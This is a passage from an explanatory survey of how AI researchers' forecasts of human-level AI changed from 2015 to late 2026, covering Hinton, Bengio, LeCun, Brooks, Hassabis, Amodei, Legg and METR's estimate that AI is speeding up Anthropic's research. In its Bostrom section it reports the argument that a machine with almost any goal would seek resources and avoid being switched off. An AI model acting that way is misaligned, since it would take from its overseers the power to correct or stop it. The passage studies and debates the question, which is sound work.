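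Ng's technical argument in 2015 was that translation programs had been trained on nearly all existing parallel text in English and Chinese, far more than a person could read in a lifetime, and still translated worse than people. This shows that the programs learned inefficiently, but not how long it would take to find a better method. Ng was also concerned about hype, because he thought people saw fast progress in specialised systems and wrongly inferred fast progress towards AGI. In a talk reported by the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017), he argued that discussion of evil AI was whitewashing a more serious problem, job losses. As head of a commercial laboratory, he had an interest in keeping customers and regulators calm, but he spoke so bluntly about job losses that this can't be the whole explanation for his views.

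### Ford's eighteen guesses

Ford asked all 23 interviewees for the year by which they thought there was a 50 percent chance of human-level AI. Five declined to answer. Of the other 18, only two let him publish their names with their guesses. Kurzweil gave the earliest year, 2029, and the roboticist Rodney Brooks gave the latest, 2200.

| Guess | Number of people |
|---|---|
| 2029 to 2040 | 4 |
| 2068 | 3 |
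| 2080 to 2098 | 4 |
| 2118 | 3 |
| 2168 to 2200 | 4 |

The mean of the 18 guesses was 2099 and the median was about 2093, so the typical answer was near the end of the century. Nobody chose a year between 2040 and 2068. Ten of the guesses were exactly 50, 80, 100 or 150 years away, which suggests that people were choosing round numbers to express "a long time" instead of calculating a date.

Ford called the survey very informal and pointed out that most others had put the 50% date between 2040 and 2050. A much larger 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers also had an earlier middle date than his. Some of his interviewees weren't AI researchers, including Bostrom and Bryan Johnson, the founder of a brain-interface company. Still, the book is unusually good evidence of what well-known researchers thought, because Ford let each of them revise their transcript before publication.

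### Rejecting the Singularity by name

When Piatetsky asked LeCun in 2014 whether AI would reach Kurzweil's Singularity, LeCun said that machines would eventually rival human intelligence but that he didn't "really believe in the singularity". He argued that progress that looks exponential may be the early part of an S-shaped curve, and that the Singularity needs growth even faster than exponential. He also suggested that futurists have an incentive to make bold predictions, especially when they want them to come true.

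Adding a friction term that grows with x to the equation for exponential growth, dx/dt = kx, produces the kind of S-shaped curve LeCun meant. The equation becomes dx/dt = kx − cx², and x levels off at k/c. When x has reached 1% of that limit, friction reduces growth by only 1%, and nobody could distinguish the curve from a true exponential. This is a good reason to distrust Kurzweil's curves, but it doesn't show where the limit is, and a curve that flattens far above human ability would still bring enormous change. LeCun's point about faster-than-exponential growth applies better to Ray Solomonoff's infinity point than to Kurzweil's forecast, since Kurzweil expected growth to stay finite.

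Four years later LeCun told Ford that he "absolutely" didn't believe in a fast takeoff, in which a machine goes from the intelligence of a rat to that of an orangutan and overtakes people a week later. He accepted that machines would help design their successors, as he said they already did, and that this would accelerate progress. He therefore agreed with much of I. J. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion and objected mainly to how fast it would happen.

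Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, made a fuller case in his 2016 paper "The Singularity May Never Be Near". He gave six reasons, of widely varying strength, why machines might not improve at a runaway pace. He did not claim that they would fail to match or surpass people.

1. **Speed is not intelligence.** A dog that thinks faster still won't play chess. This works against forecasts based on hardware alone, and Vernor Vinge had made the same point in 1993. But Good's machine is a better designer, not just a faster one, and a machine already as able as a researcher would get more done if it ran faster.
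2. **Human intelligence is not a special threshold.** Walsh saw no reason why progress should suddenly take off when machines pass the human level. No sharp jump is needed there, but the level does matter for one reason. People currently do the AI research, so machines that match them add to the number of researchers.
3. **Doing a task differs from improving at it.** A program can play superb chess and be unable to write a better chess program. That is a fair warning about specialised systems, but Good defined his machine as better at every intellectual activity, including design.
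4. **Returns may diminish.** If each improvement is half the size of the last, the total gain stays limited. Walsh showed that returns might shrink that fast, without measuring whether they do.
5. **Intelligence may have limits.** Physics restricts any computer, and some things are inherently unpredictable. Such limits would end an explosion eventually, but they would prevent one only if they lay close to the human level.
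6. **Some problems are too hard for any computer.** If a problem with n parts takes 2ⁿ steps, a machine a million times faster can handle only about 20 more parts in the same time. People face the same difficulty, however, and still design useful machines by finding approximate solutions. Nobody knew whether designing better AI was this kind of problem.

Diminishing returns is the most serious of these objections, and LeCun's friction terms are a version of it. David Chalmers had identified the same weakness in the argument for the Singularity in 2010. Walsh's paper rejects the idea of the Singularity but engages with it in detail, which few AI researchers had done since 1965.

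The first report of Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), which Eric Horvitz had launched, was much more dismissive. In "Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030", published in September 2016, a panel led by Peter Stone of the University of Texas at Austin found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind" and wrote that, unlike in the movies, there was "no race of superhuman robots on the horizon or probably even possible".

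The first statement is a modest technical judgement about the next 15 years. The second goes further than most of the researchers Ford interviewed, including LeCun, who thought human-level machines were inevitable. It also addresses a film plot instead of Good's argument. Concern about public opinion seems to have shaped the wording, because the panel also warned that fear and suspicion could slow AI's development or drive it underground. The 2009 AAAI panel had at least discussed the intelligence explosion by name before playing it down.

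### Bostrom, Russell and the argument about time

Many of these remarks were responses, directly or through the press, to Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom argued that a machine might pass quickly from human level to far beyond it, and that almost any goal would give it reasons to gather resources and avoid being switched off. People would therefore need to know how to control such a machine before they built one, and he feared that learning to control it would take longer than building it. He told The New Yorker that cranks had traditionally occupied the subject, and that academics stayed away to avoid being confused with "flaky, crackpot type of things".

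AI researchers were divided about Bostrom's book. Edward Feigenbaum, a pioneer of expert systems, called it ridiculous to discuss such things so early, because AI was "eons away". Oren Etzioni, who headed Paul Allen's AI institute and later polled his colleagues about Bostrom's claims, spoke of a "Frankenstein complex". He agreed that the field would have to face the question one day, but he wanted to see evidence first. Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon University, a member of the 2009 AAAI panel, no longer felt, as he had 25 years earlier, that there were "gaping holes" in the field's knowledge. He thought human-level AI was very far off if intelligence was a million separate tricks, but the success of computer vision suggested that it might need only a couple of dozen general methods. Richard Sutton, a leading researcher on learning by trial and error, gave a 25% chance of human-level AI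 by 2030 and a 10% chance that it would never come.

Stuart Russell, the textbook writer, became Bostrom's most prominent supporter among AI researchers. He warned his colleagues with the story of the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who in 1933 dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". Leo Szilard read the remark in the newspaper the next day, went for a walk in irritation and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. One example can't show that AI breakthroughs are close, but it shows that a leading expert's confidence doesn't guarantee they are far away.

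Russell also replied that a distant danger is still a danger. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible* he observed that nobody would ignore an asteroid just because it was due to hit the Earth in fifty years. He thought a better comparison than Ng's was a plan to move humanity to Mars without considering what people would breathe there. This is a good answer to the short version of Ng's remark, but Ng originally claimed that work on the problem would not yet be productive, and refuting that required doing some productive work. Russell tried to do this by developing designs for machines that are uncertain about what people want and learn it from their behaviour.

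When to start work on controlling AI depends on how long that work takes as well as on when AI arrives. Suppose human-level AI comes in 2068, the earlier of LeCun's two dates. If researchers need 10 years to learn how to control it, they can wait until 2058, but if they need 60, they should have started in 2008. LeCun thought control was an easier problem than building the AI, and compared worrying about it to worrying about brakes before anyone had invented the engine. Bostrom thought control was harder, and neither had much evidence. The right time to start also depends on how quickly AI would take the last steps to superintelligence. Ng told Ford that superintelligence, like overpopulation on Mars, would not appear overnight, but believers in an intelligence explosion dispute this.

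In January 2015 the physicist Max Tegmark and his Future of Life Institute brought AI researchers, legal scholars and people working on AI safety to a private meeting in Puerto Rico. The resulting open letter called for research to make AI "robust and beneficial", and the research agenda published with it included the possibility of an intelligence explosion. Hinton, LeCun, Bengio, Hassabis and Legg all signed. Signing didn't require them to agree on a date or accept the Singularity, which LeCun continued to reject. The businessman Elon Musk then pledged $10 million for grants, and academics applied for the money.

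Most researchers interested in AI's effects still worried more about privacy, unemployment, weapons and driverless cars than about longer-term risks. Bostrom told The New Yorker he feared these issues would "swallow up the concerns for the longer term".

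## 2020 to 2024: researchers who brought their dates forward, and those who did not

In 2018 the leaders of deep learning told Martin Ford that their systems needed too many examples, knew too little about the world and reasoned badly. By mid-2023 two of them, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, had cut decades from their forecasts. In the meantime, without any new theory of intelligence, companies had trained one kind of neural network on much more text with much more computing power, and it did things that career AI researchers had not expected.

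### From scaling laws to GPT-4

The network was the transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017. A transformer for language learns by predicting the next word of a text. In January 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI measured how its prediction error changes with the computing power, C, used to train it. If the network and the amount of text grow together, the error falls roughly in proportion to C^−0.05. Ten times the computing power therefore cuts the error by about 11%, and a thousand times by about 29%. These gains are small, but some of Kaplan's trends held over a more than ten-millionfold range, so a company could estimate how well a bigger model would predict text before paying for it.

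Researchers could not tell from the trends which abilities would come with a lower error. In May 2020 OpenAI described GPT-3, which was over a hundred times as large as its predecessor. When a user typed a few examples of a task, such as English words with their French translations, GPT-3 often continued the pattern correctly without further training. It picked up some tasks from three or four examples, whereas Andrew Ng had complained to Ford that a computer needed thousands of labelled pictures to learn what a mug is.

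OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023. It reported that GPT-4 had scored in the top 10% on a simulated bar exam, though a later re-analysis by Eric Martínez put the score below the 69th percentile. The researchers who changed their minds in 2023 mostly talked about their own conversations with the programs and rarely mentioned exam scores.

### Hinton and the digital copies

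Fortune (2023) quotes Hinton as saying he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether machines would become more intelligent than people. *A brief collection of Hinton's recent comments on AGI risk*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reprints the main passages from the interviews in which he described the change. He told CBS on 25 March that until quite recently he had expected "general purpose AI" in 20 to 50 years, but that it might now take 20 years or less, and he would not rule out five. In The New York Times of 1 May he gave his earlier estimate as "30 to 50 years or even longer", this time for machines smarter than people. Two days later he wrote on Twitter that he predicted 5 to 20 years "but without much confidence". Soon afterwards, as Musto reported for Fox News, he told NPR that AGI might be only five years away.

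Hinton's new forecast hardly changed between March and May 2023, since "20 years or less, perhaps five" is much the same as 5 to 20 years. But he described his earlier forecast differently in those two months, and the event he was forecasting also changed. Neither description quite matches what he had said at the time, which was "No sooner than 2070" in 2015 and 10 to 100 years for a two-hour Turing test in 2018. His forecast shortened greatly from any of these starting points, but "from 30 to 50 years down to 5 to 20" simplifies the record. He has since shortened the range again, with Fortune reporting him as saying that AGI could arrive in ten years or less.

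Hinton explained himself most fully in May at an event run by MIT Technology Review. He had given GPT-4 a puzzle about a house with white, blue and yellow rooms, in which yellow paint fades to white within a year and the owner wants every room white in two years. GPT-4 suggested painting the blue rooms yellow. This impressed Hinton because the program had to deal with time and the meaning of "fades", and he guessed that such models reasoned like someone with an IQ of 80 or 90. One puzzle is thin evidence, and he agreed that people were still better at reasoning.

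Hinton's theoretical argument was about hardware. He presented it at Cambridge on 25 May in a lecture called "Two Paths to Intelligence", according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023).

1. Digital computers all do exactly the same computation when they run the same program, so a company can run 10,000 identical copies of one network.
2. Each copy studies different data and works out how its weights should change.
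3. The copies pool these changes. If copy i proposes the change Δwᵢ, every copy makes the average change, (Δw₁ + Δw₂ + … + Δwₙ)/n, and they all stay identical.
4. Every copy has now learned from the data that all 10,000 studied.

Brains can't do this. Each is wired differently, so the connection strengths in one person's brain would be useless in another's, and people have to teach each other in words. Bengio, who adopted the argument, put the rate of speech at 39 bits per second. At that speed a person would need about 13,000 years to dictate a trillion weights of 16 bits each, while a fast network link could send them in under three minutes. The comparison somewhat overstates the machine's advantage, since a teacher passes on conclusions and not raw connection strengths, and a good textbook can spare a student from repeating centuries of other people's work.

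Engineers had trained large networks this way for years before 2023, and Hinton knew the method well. He said he changed his mind because GPT-4 made him doubt his long-held assumption that the brain had a better way of learning than computers did, which would have made the copying less important. By his rough figures, GPT-4 had about a trillion connections, against a hundred trillion in a brain, and knew perhaps a thousand times as much as any person. That works out at 100,000 times as much knowledge per connection, and he concluded that backpropagation might be a much better learning method than the brain's. But GPT-4 had also read far more than anyone could in a lifetime, and a comparison of factual knowledge leaves out much of what a brain stores, such as how to walk or recognise a face.

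Hinton's argument is a reason to expect machines to pass the human level soon after they reach it. It doesn't depend on I. J. Good's premise that machines will design better machines, because copying alone would give a machine of human ability far more experience than any human. The argument doesn't imply a date, and Hinton based his estimate of 5 to 20 years on his impression of how good the programs already were.

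Hinton gave several reasons for resigning from Google in spring 2023, a decision many people took as a measure of how alarmed he was. He said that he couldn't discuss safety freely while Google paid him. He also told MIT Technology Review's audience that he was 75 and no longer as good at technical work. A year later he told interviewers at the University of Edinburgh (2024) that he had left because he was old and had used the opportunity to warn people.

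### Bengio's two intervals and his resistance

Sources disagree about how confident Bengio was because he published two versions of his forecast. His blog post *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, of 12 August 2023, puts human-level AI at "5 to 20 years with 90% confidence". His *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, from about the same time, gives the same range as a 95% confidence interval, but for superhuman intelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people on a vast array of tasks. It is odd to be surer about the date of the harder milestone, but Bengio, following Hinton, thought human-level AI would become superhuman automatically, so he probably had a single event in mind and didn't calculate either percentage.

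He also described his earlier view in two ways, as "decades to centuries" in the August post and as 20 to 100 years in the FAQ. In 2018 he had refused to give Ford any date, so naming a fairly narrow range with high confidence was a bigger change than a shift in the dates.

Bengio gave three reasons for bringing his dates forward. First, when ChatGPT came out he looked for its failures and found some, but within a month or two he decided that such systems had largely mastered language and were essentially passing the Turing test. In 2018 he had doubted that a computer could learn what words mean from text alone. Second, GPT-4 showed clear progress in deliberate reasoning, which he calls "system 2" and had spent years trying to add to neural networks. He thought it likely that OpenAI had changed nothing fundamental and had only used more computing power and more or better data. Third, he had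 been working for over two years on a training method of his own that might close the remaining gap. Outsiders can't check how promising that method was, and researchers tend to be optimistic about their own projects.

In the FAQ he also addressed the argument, which Yann LeCun had put to Ford, that each new peak in research reveals another mountain behind it. "Very true," he replied. There might be a major obstacle that nobody had seen yet, or there might not, and companies were now spending billions of dollars to find out. To make his case for acting early, he needed to show only that nobody could rule out the short dates.

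Unusually, Bengio explained in the August post why he had resisted the conclusion. He had read a draft of Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* before it came out in 2019 and understood the argument that people might lose control of superhuman machines, but it didn't change his work. He still felt good about his research and was, he wrote, "somehow looking the other way". Human-level AI seemed so distant that the danger did too. He thought people who want to see themselves as good find it painful to suspect they have contributed to something destructive, so they look for reassuring arguments. TIME reports that he had a "visceral" reaction to ChatGPT and needed all winter and much of the spring to adjust. He also wrote that he couldn't stop thinking about his 20-month-old grandchild.

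This account is more about danger than dates, but the two are connected, because a researcher who believes that human-level AI is a century away doesn't have to ask whether his work is dangerous. The bias he described would have made long forecasts attractive to the whole field. He acknowledged that he was probably still biased in 2023, and that strong feelings could mislead people who were worried about AI as well as those who weren't.

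### Hofstadter, and what moved all three

Douglas Hofstadter changed his mind the most, because his earlier estimate had been the most distant. In 2008 he doubted that the Singularity would come within a couple of centuries. He was still skeptical in June 2022, when he published in The Economist some nonsense questions that he and a colleague had put to GPT-3. One asked when the Golden Gate Bridge had crossed Egypt for the second time, and the program answered October 2016. A year later he said on a podcast that machines might soon be far more intelligent than people. Asked what "soon" meant, he said that "some part of me says 5 years, some part of me says 20 years", and some part had no idea.

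Hofstadter's words come from *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*, a transcript that GPT-4 tidied up and the person who posted it checked against the audio. He recalled having once thought that a machine anything like a human mind was hundreds of years off. Deep Blue, the Go programs, machine translation and then ChatGPT had successively undermined that belief. He called the experience traumatic and said that he thought about it every day and found it depressing. The change was less sudden than it sounded, as he had been saying such things in private since at least 2014, and Melanie Mitchell, his former doctoral student, opened her 2019 book on AI with his fears.

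Hofstadter was most surprised that signals in these networks travel in only one direction. His books had argued that a self arises from loops, in which a mind's picture of itself feeds back into the mind, and he would never have expected deep thinking from a network without them. Readers of the transcript pointed out that a language model does have a kind of loop, because it adds each new word to the text and then processes the whole text again. They disagreed about how much information passes through this loop. Hofstadter may have misjudged what kind of machine he was looking at, but his theory had still led him to expect less from it than it delivered.

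| Researcher | On record before 2020 | Old view as recalled in 2023 | New view in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton | AI no sooner than 2070 (2015); a two-hour Turing test in 10 to 100 years (2018) | 20 to 50 years, or 30 to 50 and longer | 5 to 20 years |
| Bengio | No date, but not in the next few years (2018) | Decades to centuries, or 20 to 100 years | 5 to 20 years |
| Hofstadter | Singularity unlikely for a couple of centuries (2008) | Hundreds of years | 5 years, 20 years or no idea |

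Arguments alone had not led Bengio, Hinton or Hofstadter to change their dates. Bengio had read Russell, Hinton had discussed the subject with Nick Bostrom, and Hofstadter had debated Ray Kurzweil in public in 2000. All three gave new dates only after they had seen ChatGPT or GPT-4 at work. But the arguments determined how they interpreted their surprise. Someone who had never heard that machines might surpass human abilities could have admired GPT-4 as a very good writing tool.

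The three reversals are also not independent evidence, because Bengio cited Hinton's Cambridge talk and Hofstadter mentioned an interview in which Hinton regretted his life's work. None of the three calculated the years they gave. When Mitchell suggested asking cognitive scientists, rather than AI researchers, how soon machines would be smarter than people, Hinton replied, "I am a cognitive scientist." He was, but cognitive science had no method for predicting the date either. Many of their colleagues also brought their dates forward, and the median year for high-level machine intelligence in Katja Grace's survey was 13 years earlier in 2023 than in 2022.

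### Legg, who kept his date

In October 2023 Shane Legg told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he saw a 50% chance of AGI by 2028, the same year he had named as his median in 2011. He had formed this expectation in about 2001 after reading Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He concluded from the book that computing power and data would both grow exponentially for decades, making methods that could use more of both increasingly valuable. Kaplan's later measurements of how language models improve with more computing power and data broadly fit this view.

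Legg was right about the importance of scale well before most of the field, but less clearly right about the methods. DeepMind's best-known early systems learned by trial and error in games, while OpenAI bet most heavily on scaling up language models. A forecast based on hardware need not change when the methods do, but that makes it hard to say which new facts would have led Legg to revise his.

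### LeCun and Marcus on language models

LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, had shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio. He looked at the same systems they did but did not change his mind about them. He thought language models were useful but would not lead to human-level AI. In 2022 he proposed an alternative, in which a machine learns an internal model of the world, largely from video, and uses it to predict the results of its actions.

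One of his objections was that text leaves out what everybody knows. In January 2022 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that no model trained only on text, not even a "GPT-5000", would learn that a phone lying on a table moves when somebody pushes the table. The prediction failed within about a year, when OpenAI's models could correctly say what would happen to the phone. People evidently write enough about tables, phones and pushing for a model to infer what they leave out.

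He also argued that errors accumulate. If each word has a probability e of leading the answer off course, the chance that an answer of n words is still on course is (1 − e)ⁿ. With e at 0.1%, that chance is 37% for a thousand-word answer and about 1 in 22,000 for a ten-thousand-word answer. The arithmetic is right, but the formula assumes that later words can never repair an earlier mistake. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which it had trained to reason at length before answering. The model often went back over its own steps, and its mathematics scores rose when it spent more time, though by LeCun's formula they should have fallen.

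His third objection compared quantities of data. A large language model of 2024 had trained on about 2 × 10¹³ bytes of text. A four-year-old has been awake for some 16,000 hours, and LeCun estimated that the optic nerves carry about 20 million bytes a second, which gives

16,000 × 3,600 × 20,000,000 ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁵ bytes,

or over 50 times as much. He concluded that text could never be enough. But most of what the eyes send is repetition, since a room looks much the same from one second to the next, and children who are blind from birth grow up intelligent. The argument is stronger as an explanation of why robots lagged behind chatbots.

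LeCun brought his dates forward, though he is usually counted among those who did not. His view of language models did not change. In 2018 he put AGI 50 or perhaps 100 years away. In October 2024 he said that human-level AI would take several years, if not a decade, and could easily take much longer. He also said he didn't really disagree with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who had just written of "a few thousand days" to superintelligence. LeCun's stated estimate shortened about as much as Hinton's, even though he thought the systems that had convinced Hinton were the wrong kind. The two disagreed more sharply about control. Hinton told the University of Edinburgh interviewers that LeCun expected people to be able to make superintelligent machines do what they want because people would have built them, and that he himself did not.

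Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University who has also founded AI companies, published "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" in March 2022. He pointed out that scaling laws are observations that may stop holding, and that they measure word prediction, not understanding. He wanted systems that combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. GPT-4's release a year later made the title look wrong. In December 2022, Marcus had correctly predicted that GPT-4 would still make things up and reason unreliably, and that it would not be AGI, but the same would have been true of almost any model OpenAI could have released in 2023.

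Marcus took a bigger risk in May 2022, when he offered Elon Musk a $100,000 bet that AI would not manage three of five tasks by the end of 2029. The tasks were following a film, answering questions about a novel, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description, and turning published mathematical proofs into a form that computers can check. Musk didn't accept. AI has since progressed much faster on the code and the proofs than on the cooking.

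### Brooks's scorecard

Rodney Brooks, who had given Ford the year 2200, is the holdout whose predictions are easiest to check. On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and robotics, and space travel, and promised to score them every New Year until 2050. He expected each development "no earlier than" a given year, "by" a given year, or not in his lifetime, meaning not before 2050. He put an AI with an ongoing existence at the level of a mouse no earlier than 2030, and a robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog no earlier than 2048. He predicted that no robot in his lifetime would understand its own existence, or understand the existence of people as a six-year-old does.

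Brooks's most interesting success was a forecast that between 2023 and 2027 the field would agree on a "next big thing" beyond deep learning, and that somebody had already published the key idea. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) counts language models as that thing and the 2017 transformer paper as the idea. He admits that he did not know it would be language models and was lucky with the date. Counting language models as a step beyond deep learning is generous, because a transformer is a deep network, and he himself describes language models as built on the same old units with more layers.

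Brooks was too optimistic about conversation. He had expected a talking assistant that keeps track of long-term context to be in wide use by 2025. Language models met half of the prediction, since their talk doesn't fall into obvious patterns, but he thought they still lacked a lasting memory. He was right that progress in robots would be slow. He had said that nobody would demonstrate a robot able to cope with the steps and clutter of an ordinary American home before 2026, and by the start of that year nobody had. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, written in the summer of 2026, he saw no real chance that a robot able to help elderly people bathe, dress and get out of bed would be on sale before 2028.

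The hardest case is Waymo, Google's taxi service. In 2018 Brooks predicted that no major American city would have driverless taxis with free choice of pick-up and drop-off before 2032. By the start of 2025 San Francisco had a service that looked and felt like that, eight years ahead of his date by his own count. He doesn't fully accept it as a miss, because people at Waymo step in when the cars get confused. A power failure across much of San Francisco in December 2025 supports his point, as Waymo's cars blocked junctions when too many of them requested help from staff with dark traffic lights at once. But his prediction was about a service that passengers could use, and most passengers would say they had one.

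Brooks objected that language models produce something that sounds like an answer, which is not the same as an answer. When he first used ChatGPT, to help him adapt software to Apple's new chips, it gave him detailed instructions for library functions that did not exist. By 2026 he thought that coding assistants had made real progress. He credited the checks that companies had put around the models, and expected more from such checks than from further training.

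Brooks's forecasts and Hinton's conflict less than they seem to, because they date different events. Brooks predicts when a technology will work reliably in ordinary homes and streets, and he complains that people confuse the speed of research with the speed of deployment. Hinton and Bengio predicted when a machine would first have an ability. A program could match people at most intellectual work while no robot could safely help an old man out of the bath.

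The form of the predictions also makes it harder for Brooks to be wrong. "No earlier than 2048" fails only if the robot dog arrives before then, so someone who thought it would never arrive could safely make the same forecast. In 2018 that was a fair way to bet against companies promising driverless cars within a couple of years. But such a forecast gives little idea of when something will arrive, and the wording matters more as the dates get closer. The mouse prediction can be checked from 2030, and in 2018 Brooks wrote that he would need a new blog post to explain what he meant by it.

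## 2025 to December 2026: forecasts of a few years, and the researchers who dispute them

In January 2025 the heads of three leading AI companies spoke as if human-level AI were close. Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said that AGI was "probably three to five years away". Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted at the World Economic Forum that AI would surpass almost all humans at almost all tasks within two to three years.

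They had just seen the results of a new training method. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, learned by trial and error on problems whose answers a program could check. The model wrote out its reasoning, and OpenAI adjusted its weights to make successful reasoning more likely. It answered difficult science questions about as well as people with doctorates in the subject. Three months later OpenAI announced o3, which it said could solve 25% of a set of very hard mathematics problems, almost none of which o1 could solve. The method also produces training data, because a company can train the next model on the correct solutions. It works less well where nobody can quickly tell a good answer from a bad one, as in writing or business strategy.

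### Hassabis and Amodei

Hassabis has given so many ranges that choosing two of them can make his forecast look either steady or fast-moving.

| When | Time to AGI | Implied date |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2024 | Perhaps as soon as 10 years | About 2034 |
| January 2025 | 3 to 5 years | 2028 to 2030 |
| December 2025 | 5 to 10 years | 2030 to 2035 |
| Early 2026 | 3 to 5 years | 2029 to 2031 |
| May 2026 | Around 2030, possibly sooner | 2030 or earlier |
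| October 2026 | 2 to 3 years | 2028 or 2029 |

Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* attributes the December 2025 figure to an Axios interview. The early 2026 figure comes from the October 2026 *WSJ Magazine* profile, in which Hassabis gave his latest range and said he was "updating nearer and nearer". But The Free Press Journal notes that other outlets report longer ranges from his appearances at Davos and at a summit in India in February, so the press accounts don't form a consistent series.

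His latest forecast is nearer than his December 2025 forecast, but not nearer than his January 2025 one. In January 2025 he forecast three to five years, with a midpoint of January 2029. In October 2026 he forecast two to three years, with a midpoint of April 2029. He does not appear to have loosened his definition, since in October 2026 he still meant the full range of human cognitive abilities. In an April interview he said that models still could not learn continuously from new experience, had poor memories and made basic mistakes in reasoning. He also acknowledged in 2026 that he meant some of his urgent language to make governments and economists take the subject more seriously, which is a reason to treat his exact numbers with some caution.

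Amodei avoids the term AGI and writes instead of "powerful AI", a system that is more capable than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and can work alone for days or weeks. In October 2024 he wrote that it could come as early as 2026, which was not a median estimate. His Davos forecast in January 2025 implied 2027 or the start of 2028. In a January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, he wrote that powerful AI could be as little as one to two years away, though it might take much longer. This was one year less than he had forecast at Davos a year earlier, so the implied date had not changed.

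In March 2025 Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Anthropic, which makes coding tools, reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote over 80% of the code merged at the company in May 2026, about eight months after his deadline. Amodei got the date wrong, but he was roughly right that AI would come to write most code, at least at Anthropic.

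On 12 September 2026 Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which said that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". He asked AI companies to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside the companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. He committed Anthropic to accepting outside evaluators unilaterally. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI among the call's supporters, and Jensen Huang of the chip-maker Nvidia and President Trump among its opponents.

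Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. Investors would pay more for a company that seemed close to automating research, which gave Amodei a reason to sound confident about short timelines. But a slowdown would cost Anthropic revenue, so his call for one is some evidence that he believes what he says.

### Legg's first change of date

For about fifteen years, Shane Legg gave 2028 as his median forecast, first for human-level machine intelligence and later for minimal AGI. In November 2026 he raised his probability of minimal AGI before 2028 to over 50%, and on 25 November he put it at 65%.

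Legg's earlier forecast gave minimal AGI a 50% chance "by 2028", and his later one gave it a 65% chance "before 2028", which means by the end of 2027. If "by 2028" meant by the end of that year, he raised the probability and moved the deadline a year earlier. If it meant by the start of the year, he only raised the probability. The milestone is the same in both forecasts, so his expectation changed, not his definition. The change is modest, and it still leaves a 35% chance that minimal AGI arrives in 2028, later or never. Legg works for a company that benefits if people expect AGI soon, but he held the same date for years when it was bad for his reputation.

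### The evidence that AI was speeding up AI research

In the spring of 2026, Benjamin Todd, who founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours, thought it was too early to tell whether AI had begun to speed up its own development. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, he pointed to Mythos, a new Anthropic model with dramatic hacking abilities, as a possible sign. But Mythos was a single data point, and an unusually large increase in the computing power used to train it might explain its lead.

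Anthropic's own figures were hard to interpret. In its June post, it reported that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024, but The Decoder quotes it as admitting that this was "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". In a March survey of 130 employees, the median answer was that Mythos had quadrupled their output, and Anthropic thought the true figure was a bit lower. METR (2026), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that measures what AI models can do, had already criticised an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff. It said that the sample was small and the questions too coarse, and that its own research had found that people judge such gains badly.

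Thomas Kwa of METR tried to estimate researchers' productivity gains from the amount of code they produced. Kwa (2026) assumed that a line of code was worth as much as before and used standard economic models of how coding combines with the rest of a researcher's work. Every model he tried implied that researchers had become more than twice as productive. For example, if research output grows with the cube root of the amount of code and nothing else improves, eight times the code doubles the output, because 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. Kwa stressed that others at METR disagreed with his assumptions, and the estimate would be lower if the code were longer or poorer.

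In September Anthropic published a different measure, the share of its AI research that Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the trend is probably more reliable than the percentages themselves.

The most influential evidence came from METR on 5 November 2026. Four of its researchers had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, where they saw test scores for unreleased models and data on training, and interviewed about 15 staff. Zvi quotes their report at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR concluded that as of October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The researchers would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times, a range based on their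 judgement rather than a calculated confidence interval.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests into one number. METR found that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate had increased as newer models were added. Anthropic had put it at 1.5 or more in September and at 1.7 in the technical documentation of its Haiku 5.5 model. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes models that Anthropic had not released.

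METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that "perhaps" 80% of the current acceleration came from Anthropic's use of AI in its research, though other causes probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025. Anthropic's staff mostly used AI as an assistant. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that METR found AI could not yet make very significant contributions on its own to the most important stages of training, but METR saw signs that autonomous work would soon matter more.

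Employees who used Anthropic's best internal model told METR in informal polls that they were about 12 times as productive with it. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. Even if they were accurate, the company would not move 12 times as fast, because experiments also need computing power and researchers would still have to wait for results.

### How well METR's estimate holds up

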